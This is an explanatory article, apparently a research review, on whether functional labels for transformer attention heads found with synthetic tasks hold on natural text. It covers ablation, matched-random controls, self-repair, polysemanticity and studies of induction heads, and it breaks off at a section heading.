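# Do model components labelled with synthetic tasks keep their function on natural data?

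## What does a label on a model component claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Researchers often name a part after its function. They call a part that continues repeated sequences an "induction head", a part that copies a person's name into the answer a "name mover head", and a part that fetches a fact from a long document a "retrieval head". The name usually comes from tests on artificial inputs, such as strings of random tokens or sentences built from a template. People then tend to use the name as though the part did the same job on every input.

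Only measurements on ordinary text can show whether a component's label holds outside the test that produced it. This matters for safety because a developer who monitors or switches off the component labelled "deception" is relying on that label to hold. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain regions that they identify with a short scan called a functional localiser.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can measure or alter on its own. A label is the name of a function that someone has assigned to a component. A diagnostic task is an artificial set of inputs built to reveal one function. Natural data is text or conversation that nobody wrote to test the component, such as web pages or real users' messages.

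### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove one of them and keep the rest.

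Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, an old and modest model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every position a head spreads a fixed amount of attention over the tokens so far, and then adds to the residual stream a vector that it computes from the tokens it attended to. In symbols:

output at position i = W × (sum over positions j up to i of A(i, j) × x(j))

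Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention from i to j, and W is the matrix that determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends and what it writes are separable, since different weights produce A and W. A picture of a head's attention therefore doesn't show what the head writes. For example, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to a name and make the model more likely to output it, while two other heads also attend to names but make the model less likely to output them.

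Layers of neurons sit between the attention layers, with 3,072 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. A model can also represent something without a dedicated neuron, along a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers in a vector. Researchers often look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds the model's activations (the vectors the model computes as it runs) from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a sparse feature, and people usually label it by reading the texts on which it is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution that this training finds one dictionary that rebuilds the activations well but does not show that it is the only one.

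### Three diagnostic tasks

In the repeated random tokens task, the experimenter draws a sequence of random tokens and shows it to the model more than once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on this task. When a token A appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time, and raises the model's probability of B. The head's score is its average attention to those B tokens, between 0 and 1.

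Indirect object identification is the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the right answer is "John". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. They picked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

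The needle-in-a-haystack task hides a short sentence, the "needle", in a long, unrelated document and then asks the model for the needle's content. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle that it copies. They counted a head as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token the model is producing. They labelled a head a "retrieval head" if its score passed 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads did.

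Researchers build inputs like these because ordinary text offers a model several ways to reach the same prediction. After "Harry", "Potter" is a likely token whether or not the name occurred a page earlier. On random tokens, only the repetition helps the model predict what comes next. As Olsson and colleagues argue, this rules out a head that merely attends to earlier words that would plausibly come next. Similarly, Wu and colleagues checked that models could not answer their needle-test questions from memory. Newer models may have seen the original 2023 needle in training, so *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) substituted a freshly generated random identifier, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a "secret passphrase" of five random characters.

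An artificial task also has a known right answer and needs few examples. Olsson and colleagues average each head's score over just ten. On natural data, researchers must first decide where the function applies. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) kept only positions in web text where the next token had already appeared in the context. That is a sensible filter for induction, but it must also let through many repetitions of "the", which a model can predict from grammar alone.

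Random tokens give the experimenter control, but they leave a head almost nothing to do besides the tested task. A head that performs five functions in ordinary text may perform only one of them in the test, and so appear specialized for it.

### Ablation and the matched-random control

Scores of this kind describe what a head does but don't show whether the model needs it. To test that, researchers ablate the component, which means they remove its contribution and measure what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input.

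The choice of ablation method affects the result. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on a component's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences from the same template, with three unrelated names in place of the usual pair. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name occurred twice. Rushing and Nanda (2024) add in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that zero ablation can markedly change the overall size of the residual stream. Zero-ablating one head in a 160-million-parameter model sometimes made the right answer more likely, although the head's output had favoured that answer.

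Damage after an ablation is also weak evidence by itself, since a model may get worse whichever part a researcher removes. A matched-random control addresses this by ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. Xu ran this comparison on a 124-million-parameter model with a version of the repeated random tokens task. The intact model got 16.1% of the continuations right. Without six selected heads it got 0.85%, and without six random heads from the same layers it got 10.6%. So 5.5 of the roughly 15 points lost would also have been lost by ablating random heads. Xu then ablated the selected heads one at a time. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points for each of three heads, all induction heads, and by a point or less for each of the other three. Ablating a group of heads can therefore have a large effect even if half of them contribute very little.

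### Four claims in one name

A researcher who calls a component an induction head may be claiming any of these:

- The head responds to the pattern. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.
- The head contributes to the behaviour. Without it, the model continues repeated sequences less well.
- Induction is the head's main role. Most of what it does for the model on natural data is induction.
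- The behaviour depends on this head alone. Without it, the model does no induction worth mentioning.

Attention patterns can support only the claim about response, even on natural data. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, and measured them on ten English stories of about a thousand words each. Trott still describes the attention pattern as "necessary but not sufficient" for establishing a head's function. For example, some heads attend to a name but suppress it.

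Ablation with a control supports the claim about contribution for the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits with refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. Suppose that altering a model's activations at one layer changes the refusal rate. This shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the finding will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal). According to Joshi and colleagues, papers often report one kind of evidence in language that only a stronger kind would justify.

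Supporting the claim about a main role requires surveying what the component does elsewhere, because it may have other uses. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2 small that behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens. A textbook induction head copies a token into the prediction, but in the indirect-object sentences these heads gave later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, so that the later heads could avoid it. The test on random tokens was accurate but did not reveal this use.

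Olsson and colleagues separated the claim that a behaviour depends on one component from the weaker claims. They asked how far induction heads explain in-context learning (a model's tendency to predict better as the context grows longer), and graded their evidence for "contributes some" and "contributes majority" separately. They rated the evidence for both as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but the evidence for "contributes majority" in large models was correlational. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits (sets of components that carry out a task together), either of which is enough to produce the answer. An investigator who found one would have a complete and working explanation of the behaviour, but might wrongly conclude that the behaviour depends on that circuit, even though deleting the whole circuit would not change the behaviour.

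These claims can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. A head might be the only one in its model that does induction but mostly do something else, or it might do only induction alongside fifty others like it. Showing that a task is a head's main role therefore takes a different measurement from showing that the head is solely responsible for the task.

### Natural share and coverage

Call the two numbers natural share and coverage (neither name is standard in the literature). Both start from the effect of a component on a token, which is the rise in the model's loss on that token when a researcher ablates the component. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. An effect of 0.30 nats means that the ablation cuts the probability of the right token by about 26%. With all effects averaged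 over a large sample of natural data:

natural share = component's effect through the labelled function ÷ component's total effect

coverage = component's effect through the labelled function ÷ what the function is worth to the whole model

An invented example shows how far both can lie from a diagnostic score. A head scores 0.9 on repeated random tokens. In ordinary text it does induction on 4% of tokens, with a mean effect of 0.30 nats, and something else on 20% of tokens, with a mean effect of 0.10 nats. Per token of text this comes to:

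induction: 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012 nats

everything else: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 nats

natural share of induction: 0.012 ÷ 0.032 = 37.5%

Suppose also that all the induction in the model is worth 0.06 nats per token. Then the head's coverage is 0.012 ÷ 0.06, or 20%. The label describes less than half of the head's work, and the head does a fifth of the model's induction. Neither figure can be calculated from the head's score of 0.9. A head with the same score that did only induction would have a natural share of 100%, but its coverage could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%, depending on how much induction other components did.

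Whether coverage or natural share matters more depends on how the label will be used. If a developer deletes a component to stop a behaviour, low coverage means that the behaviour largely survives, and a low natural share means that much of the damage is to other things the model does. If the developer instead monitors the component to detect the behaviour, low coverage tends to cause missed cases and a low natural share tends to cause false alarms.

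The formulas are hard to apply because someone has to decide, token by token, which function the head was performing. Some heads lower the probability of the right token, so their effects are negative, and a total that mixes gains and losses can make the ratio meaningless unless the researcher reports them separately. Effects also don't simply add across components. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a codeword from earlier in the text, which it did with 84% accuracy, and found four heads that mattered. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, 37 in total, but ablating all four together lowered it by 69. An estimate of coverage based on ablating one head at a time would have missed almost half of the group's effect.

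### Polysemanticity

A component is polysemantic if it has several unrelated functions, like the head in the invented example. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a real one, a head that promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "three" after "two". The paper found that in the passages where this head helped prediction most, it sometimes did this and sometimes completed acronyms from words earlier in the text, a function with no obvious connection to the first.

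*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten sparse features most closely associated with each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. It found that the ten features were related to one another in 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. This estimate is rough. It could be too low, because a head whose top ten features are related may still have another function, or too high, because features that look unrelated to a human reader may share a more abstract pattern.

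Ablation is less useful for labelling a head that is polysemantic. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the experimenter learns that the head is important but not what it is important for. In the invented example, ablating the head over a whole corpus would give an effect of 0.032 nats per token, without showing that this figure has two parts. On a diagnostic task, the same ablation would show only a loss of induction, which would make the label look better founded than it is.

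### Self-repair

Self-repair has the opposite effect. Other components make up for the one a researcher has ablated, so it looks less important than it is. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small at once. These heads write the answer in the indirect-object task, but the difference between the right name's logit and the other name's fell by only 5%, because heads that don't normally move the name to the output had taken over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later attributed 39% of the repair to two heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the name movers gone, these heads had less to suppress, and their weaker opposition made up for part of the lost support.

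All this concerned one family of templated sentences, and self-repair might have been a peculiarity of them. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda showed that it was not. They ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, an openly available model, over a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which its developers had trained it, and they repeated the exercise on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and a Llama model with seven billion parameters. For each head they compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. The other quantity is how far that logit actually moves when the head is gone. Then:

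self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In one example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up about 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed this kind of repair on general text.

The repair was partial on average. For the same head, it varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Part of the repair happens because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they advise treating the number as a rough indication.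 It also suggests that "repair" is too purposeful a word for some of what happens, since an ablation puts a model into states that real inputs may never produce.

Rushing and Nanda's findings are fairly reassuring for anyone mapping circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when ablation understates their effect. They make an exception for narrow sets of inputs, where other components may fully compensate for the ablated one. Diagnostic tasks are narrow by design, so this exception may apply to them. Ablating the name movers, for example, hardly changed the output.

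Self-repair also makes natural share ambiguous. Suppose that other components compensate for half of the invented head's contribution on the tokens where it does induction, and for none of it elsewhere. The head then contributes 0.60 nats on the induction tokens, of which ablation reveals 0.30. Counted by contribution, induction accounts for 0.024 of the head's 0.044 nats per token, so its natural share is about 55% instead of 37.5%, and the head is mostly an induction head. Rushing and Nanda raise the extreme form of this difficulty when they ask whether a component that the model repairs perfectly is irrelevant, or important and compensated for. The answer probably depends on whether someone plans to switch the component off and needs to know what the model will lose, or plans to monitor it and needs to know what it computes.

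## Do heads labelled as induction heads do induction in ordinary text?

Induction heads should be an easy case for a label that comes from artificial inputs, because their function is simple and it's clear what to look for in ordinary text, namely a sequence that occurs twice. In the few models researchers have tested, heads identified using random tokens also help continue repeated sequences in web text. There is much less evidence that induction is most of what these heads do, and some evidence against it.

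### Two definitions

The name has one definition by mechanism and another by behaviour. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for a mechanism that they found in small models with two attention layers and no neurons. It takes a pair of heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it, and adds a record of that earlier token to the residual stream.
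2. An induction head in the second layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It attends there and copies the token at that position into the prediction.

In the notation used earlier for attention heads:

previous-token head: A(j, j − 1) ≈ 1, so x(j) comes to contain a record of token j − 1

induction head: A(i, j) is large if the record in x(j) matches token i

copying: W × x(j) raises the logit of token j

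Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After the name first appears, the position of "ley" holds a record that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head uses that record to attend to "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues needed a definition for large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse, so they chose one based on behaviour. A head qualifies if it shows both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* writes the usual prefix-matching score as a formula. For a string of N tokens shown twice, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives:

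prefix-matching score = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × sum of A(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Position i − N + 1 is where the token that followed the current one the first time stands. The copying score comes from a separate string of 25 random tokens without any repetition:

copying score = rise in the logit of the attended token ÷ total rise in all logits, rescaled to run from −1 to 1

A head scores 1 if it raises only the token it attends to, and −1 if it raises only others.

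Many later papers use only the first score, so they label heads by attention alone. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a search for training examples that promote induction heads worked less well with a score based only on where the head attends than with one based on the whole head, which suggests that attention alone misses relevant information. The cut-off also varies. Olsson and colleagues treat the scores as a continuum, while Xu requires a head to attend to the right position at least 50 times as much as to an average one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model, so they would label about 20 heads in a 1,024-head model as induction heads regardless of what those heads do.

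A head can satisfy the behavioural definition without using the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Because the mechanism and the behaviour share a name, claims about one are easily mistaken for claims about the other. Researchers roughly understand the mechanism in toy models, and heads picked by their behaviour may drive in-context learning in large models. It doesn't follow that researchers understand how large models learn in context, because the heads picked by behaviour may not use the mechanism found in toy models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) at least acknowledges in a footnote that it identifies induction heads by behaviour,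 that a true one needs mechanistic verification, and that it keeps the plain term for simplicity.

### Random tokens may show a fallback

A head that does something more elaborate on real text might do plain induction on random tokens only because they contain no other pattern to use. Its high score would then reflect a fallback, and the label would leave out the more elaborate behaviour. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility when they guessed that some heads implement a more general algorithm that "reverts" to copying on a repeated sequence.

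Some heads that score as induction heads also match more abstract patterns. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model has a prefix-matching score of 0.85, well inside the usual range for an induction head. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, this head attends to the word in the earlier languages that comes next in meaning, skipping forwards or backwards where the word order differs. Its copying score is only 0.20, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first. Another head scored 0.94 for prefix matching. It was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple pineapple: 3", where the number encodes a combination of categories (month or colour, animal or fruit), and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

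These heads don't obviously refute the label. Literal copying can be seen as translation from English into English, so one rule, "find the most similar earlier case and continue as it did", could cover everything they do. The translation head is an induction head if "induction" means that rule, though the label is then vague. If "induction" means only literal repetition, translation counts as other work and lowers the share of the head's behaviour on natural text that the label covers. People who disagree about whether the label holds may be disagreeing about how broad it is. A safety case would usually need the narrow definition, because the broad one rules out very little.

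Two of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification are in the top 10% of heads for both prefix matching and copying. Their behaviour on random tokens alone would not distinguish them from induction heads.

The test can also miss heads. In one informally reported experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers replaced the distant part of the text that a head received with unrelated text and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads relied heavily on the distant context but scored low on the induction test. It is unknown whether they use that context for a form of induction that only real text triggers or for something else. Olsson and colleagues also noticed that some heads which did prefix matching on real data scored anomalously low when the random string lacked the special token that normally opens a text.

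### Testing the mechanism

In 2022 researchers used causal scrubbing to test the textbook mechanism on web text. In this method, researchers write down which information a component is supposed to use, replace all other information with values from an unrelated text, and check whether the model still performs as well. If the description is complete, performance should not drop.

Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no neurons. They picked two induction heads by looking at attention patterns on the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". They then took passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and kept only the positions where the current token was on a list. A token got onto the list if copying what had followed it earlier in the text predicted the next token better, on average, than general statistics about which tokens follow which. At these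 positions the intact model had a loss of 0.160. With the two heads' outputs taken from an unrelated text, the loss was 0.213. Each hypothesis about the heads then got a score:

gap recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) ÷ (0.213 − 0.160)

| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The current token and the record from the previous-token head | 35% |
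| Also what the other first-layer heads typically add from the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, when deciding where to attend | 76% |
| Also the full output of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 91% |
| The 76% version, with those three heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The textbook account was therefore a poor description even of the kind of model that inspired it. Its parts did better when tested separately. Restricting only what the heads copy recovered 90% of the gap, restricting only the records they search through recovered 79%, and restricting only what they search for recovered 51%. The account's main error was omitting what the other first-layer heads typically add. Including this raised the total from 35% to 62%, and letting the heads use the last three tokens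 when deciding where to attend added another 14 points. The experimenters went on to the 86% version, although it scores below the 91% version, because it makes more specific claims.

These percentages are better evidence about the mechanism than about the label. The experimenters chose positions where induction tends to help, so they could not detect other work that the heads do elsewhere. A hypothesis also scores well if it preserves the information the heads need, however they use it. A head that used the last three tokens for two purposes would score as well as one that used them only for induction, and the experimenters thought their heads probably did other things too.

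Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to testing the label in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Scherlis, also working with two-layer attention-only models, replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised pattern that attends only to the first token of the text and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that ablating the head would have caused, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. So about three quarters of the head's effect came from attention that fits the label. No other result on induction heads comes closer to measuring how much of a head's effect on natural text fits its label, but this one concerns a toy model and Scherlis did not specify the text. The remaining quarter could be other functions or looser matching. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves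 that the circuit can do looser matching. As attention becomes very sharp, the circuit approaches exact counting of earlier matches, and with softer attention it can combine evidence from longer and shorter matches. The proof does not show what trained heads do.

### Ablation on web text

The most direct check for larger models is to find heads on synthetic sequences and then ablate them on natural data. Xu did this in May 2026 with OLMoE, an open model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token. Each synthetic sequence contained a random pair A B somewhere in 256 tokens and ended with a second A. Four heads passed the attention threshold. Ablating them on OpenWebText reduced the model's accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating matched-random heads in the same layers, and lowered the logit of the correct token 13.5 times as much.

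The same comparison gave a much weaker result on the synthetic sequences. Ablating the four heads took accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but ablating random heads in the same layers also lowered it by 3.5 points, a ratio of only 1.4. Xu's explanation is that these layers contain many other heads that do something close to induction. It's a little surprising that the label looks better supported on web text than on the kind of input that produced it, and the random control may be part of the reason. When Xu repeated a similar control on synthetic data with eight new random draws, accuracy ended up anywhere between 3.9% and 15.6%, so removing random heads often improved it. The web text comparison used a single draw, and Xu reports only ratios, without the underlying losses. If removing the random heads did almost no damage, a modest effect from removing the four heads could produce a large ratio.

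Even so, the labelled heads probably do contribute to induction on natural text. In support, Xu reports that ablating heads found on synthetic sequences in Pythia-410M, a smaller dense model, also raised the loss on natural text. Xu goes further and concludes that the circuit found on synthetic data is *the* circuit doing induction on real text, but that would also require showing that no other heads do much of it.

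Xu's results don't show whether induction is the heads' main role. Xu tested only positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, so a head could have had twice as much effect at all the other positions without changing the result. Estimating how much of a head's effect on ordinary text comes from induction would require ablating the same heads at the excluded positions too, then sorting the damage by function. A head's main label can also miss an important function. Xu classes one head in Pythia-410M primarily as attending to the first token of the text, but ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on synthetic induction.

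Two other studies ablated induction heads over unfiltered text but measured something less specific. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In most of their models, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the later token. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this difference. For most other heads, ablation increased it, apparently because a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context. The measure is awkward because it can go up when the model gets worse.

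Yin and Steinhardt repeated the measurement on 10,000 passages from the Pile, with 12 models of up to seven billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the advantage more than ablating the other kind of head they studied, though the difference shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones, which fits poorly with the earlier result. Unlike the attention-only models in the earlier study, however, these small models have layers of neurons. Both studies support the view that induction heads contribute to the advantage on natural data. The evidence from the attention-only models goes further and suggests that the benefit of a longer context depends on the induction heads as a group.

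### How often does ordinary text call for induction?

A head can only do induction when the text repeats something. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.7% of tokens in the Pile complete a pair of tokens already present in the same context. At those positions, copying from the right earlier place would have given the right answer. Many of the pairs must be ones like "of the", which a model can predict without looking back, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how often induction could be useful.

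Induction can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions of individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter* as its induction heads formed. The model became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An average over a large corpus combines such improvements and declines into one number.

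Induction seems to play a much smaller role when it is measured by attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. Oskin excluded positions, such as the first token, that receive attention when a head has nothing to contribute. Of the remaining attention, 1.7% went to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Another 1.7% went to looser matches of the same kind, based on the model's internal state instead of the token itself. Half of the attention went to the current token and the 64 before it.

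The census also suggests that most heads have no single main role. Oskin rated one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of its attention. Induction or something similar was the most common operation in at most 43 heads.

Oskin did not report these shares separately for the heads that would pass the standard induction test, so the total could hide a few specialists. Attention also doesn't show how much a head affects the prediction. A head might attend diffusely most of the time, with little effect, and then sharply change the prediction on the few tokens where it copies. Oskin found something like this in sixteen heads in the middle and later layers, which read from earlier occurrences of the current word. The rule "copy what followed it there" applied at between a tenth and a fifth of positions, and it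 predicted the model's next token better than any rule that ignored attention. Novels also probably contain less repetition than code or contracts. Even so, the census is evidence against assuming that induction is the main role of a head, and it comes from a larger model than most of the ablations.

A head that is usually inactive does not necessarily have several roles. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measured how far each head's output departs from what its average attention would predict. On generic text, the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B ranked 203rd of 208 because the repetition that triggers it is rare. On repeated text, induction heads rose the most in the rankings. Not all heads that use context rank low, and several known ones came near the top. An induction head could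 be inactive on 95% of tokens and still have a natural share of 100% if everything it does on the other 5% is induction.

Even an active induction head may do more than copy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied the three heads in GPT-2 small with the highest prefix-matching scores. All three put more than 60% of their attention on the first token, where heads usually attend when they are inactive. Forcing one of them to attend only to the first token significantly reduced the activity of an "entropy neuron" in the last layer. Entropy neurons adjust how confident the model's prediction is, so this head appears to affect confidence as well as which token the model predicts. Whether that counts as induction again depends on how broadly the label is defined.

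### Other heads that do similar work

Copying a word doesn't have to go token by token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. Their prompts contained a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which a model might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random string then came again, followed by "w". They took each head's output at the position just before this second "w" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced:

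concept-copying score = P("ax") with the inserted output − P("ax") without it

When the next token is "w" and the one after it is "ax", a head that copies single tokens would not be expected to make "ax" more likely, so a head that does is probably copying the whole word. A matching score identifies ordinary token-level induction heads, using random tokens instead of the word and measuring the effect on the next token instead of the one after. The two sets of heads overlapped little in any of the four models, each of which has about seven or eight billion parameters.

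Feucht and colleagues then ablated the two groups of heads separately while the models copied or transformed lists of words. Without the token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it still copied English words, translated, and produced synonyms. Without the concept-level heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-level heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama-3-8B likewise rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form when asked to repeat it.

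This makes it hard to generalise from random tokens to text. Random tokens have no meaning, so only the token-level heads can copy them, and ablating these heads appears to severely impair copying. English words can be copied either by these heads or through their meaning. The token-level heads therefore contribute to copying meaningful text but are not solely responsible for it, and they may account for far less of the copying in natural data than the diagnostic task implies. The word lists are also artificial, so how much each route contributes in running text is still unknown.

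The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning has run into a similar difficulty. In a few-shot prompt, a model sees several worked examples of a task and then a new case. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix matching, with a random control from the same layers, and linked the damage to few-shot learning to the heads' induction function. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find these, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, and replaced one head's output with its average over correct examples:

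function-vector score = P(right answer) with the replacement − P(right answer) without it

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. So Yin and Steinhardt ablated the induction heads again, this time sparing any that were among the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy then fell about as much as it did when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

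A matched-random control could not have revealed this, because it shows only that the selected heads matter more than others in their layers, not that they matter because of the function in their label. If a second function tends to occur in the same heads, its effects will be wrongly attributed to the labelled function. The few-shot results are evidence that some heads labelled as induction heads have another important role, and evidence against the idea that few-shot learning in larger models depends on induction heads.

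Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model, HAPAX, without any loss on the 31.7% of tokens that induction could predict, so that training didn't reward copying. Compared with a normally trained model, HAPAX developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower. On tasks that don't require copying the answer from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, it did better on 13 of the 21 where the difference was statistically significant. It did much worse on some others, with 16% accuracy at judging sentiment, against 64% for the normal model, and 7% at classifying news stories, against 35%. Those tasks have only a few possible answers, most of which appear among the examples in the prompt, so the normal model may have been copying. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that contained the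 right answer, HAPAX did better in 20 of 21 significant comparisons.

So a model can learn many in-context tasks with little induction, and the abstract kinds of in-context learning do not *have* to depend on induction heads. This does not establish what the heads in a normally trained model do, because a model trained differently may find another solution.

### One label, different heads

Heads with the same label don't all behave alike. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied a cluster of five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth spread its attention over the neighbouring tokens as well. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition,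 two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

They then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the same token had different successors depending on the version. After a few repetitions, most of the heads attended mainly to successors from the matching version. This requires more context than the single preceding token used in the textbook mechanism. Evidence from Oskin's sixteen heads in Mistral-7B, tested on real prose, supports the same conclusion. A rule that looked for the longest matching run of tokens chose the same earlier occurrence as the heads only about half the time. Saanum and Schulz measured only attention, on artificial repetitions, so their results support the claim that these heads respond to the pattern and show that the response varies.

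*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds ablations for models of the same family. Without their induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it could do part of the task. The paper tested natural language with a simple constructed sentence, which is weak evidence for a claim about ordinary text.

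A label can also stop being accurate during training. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that fell as the new function emerged, and they saw no head change in the other direction. Xu found more stability late in training. In a 124-million-parameter model, the same five heads passed the induction threshold after training on one corpus and after further training on another. This is a weak test, because both corpora were English web text and the second stage was short. A developer who labels heads in an early version of a model would still need to recheck them in the finished one.

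## What have other labelled attention heads turned out to do?

Researchers have come closer with one head in GPT-2 small than with any induction head to measuring how much of a head's effect on ordinary text its label covers. They had given this head, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), two labels based on artificial tasks before anyone surveyed what it does on web text. Both labels turned out to describe special cases of a broader function. In similar checks, other heads turned out to have several unrelated functions. Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on how researchers define retrieval.

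### One head, three labels

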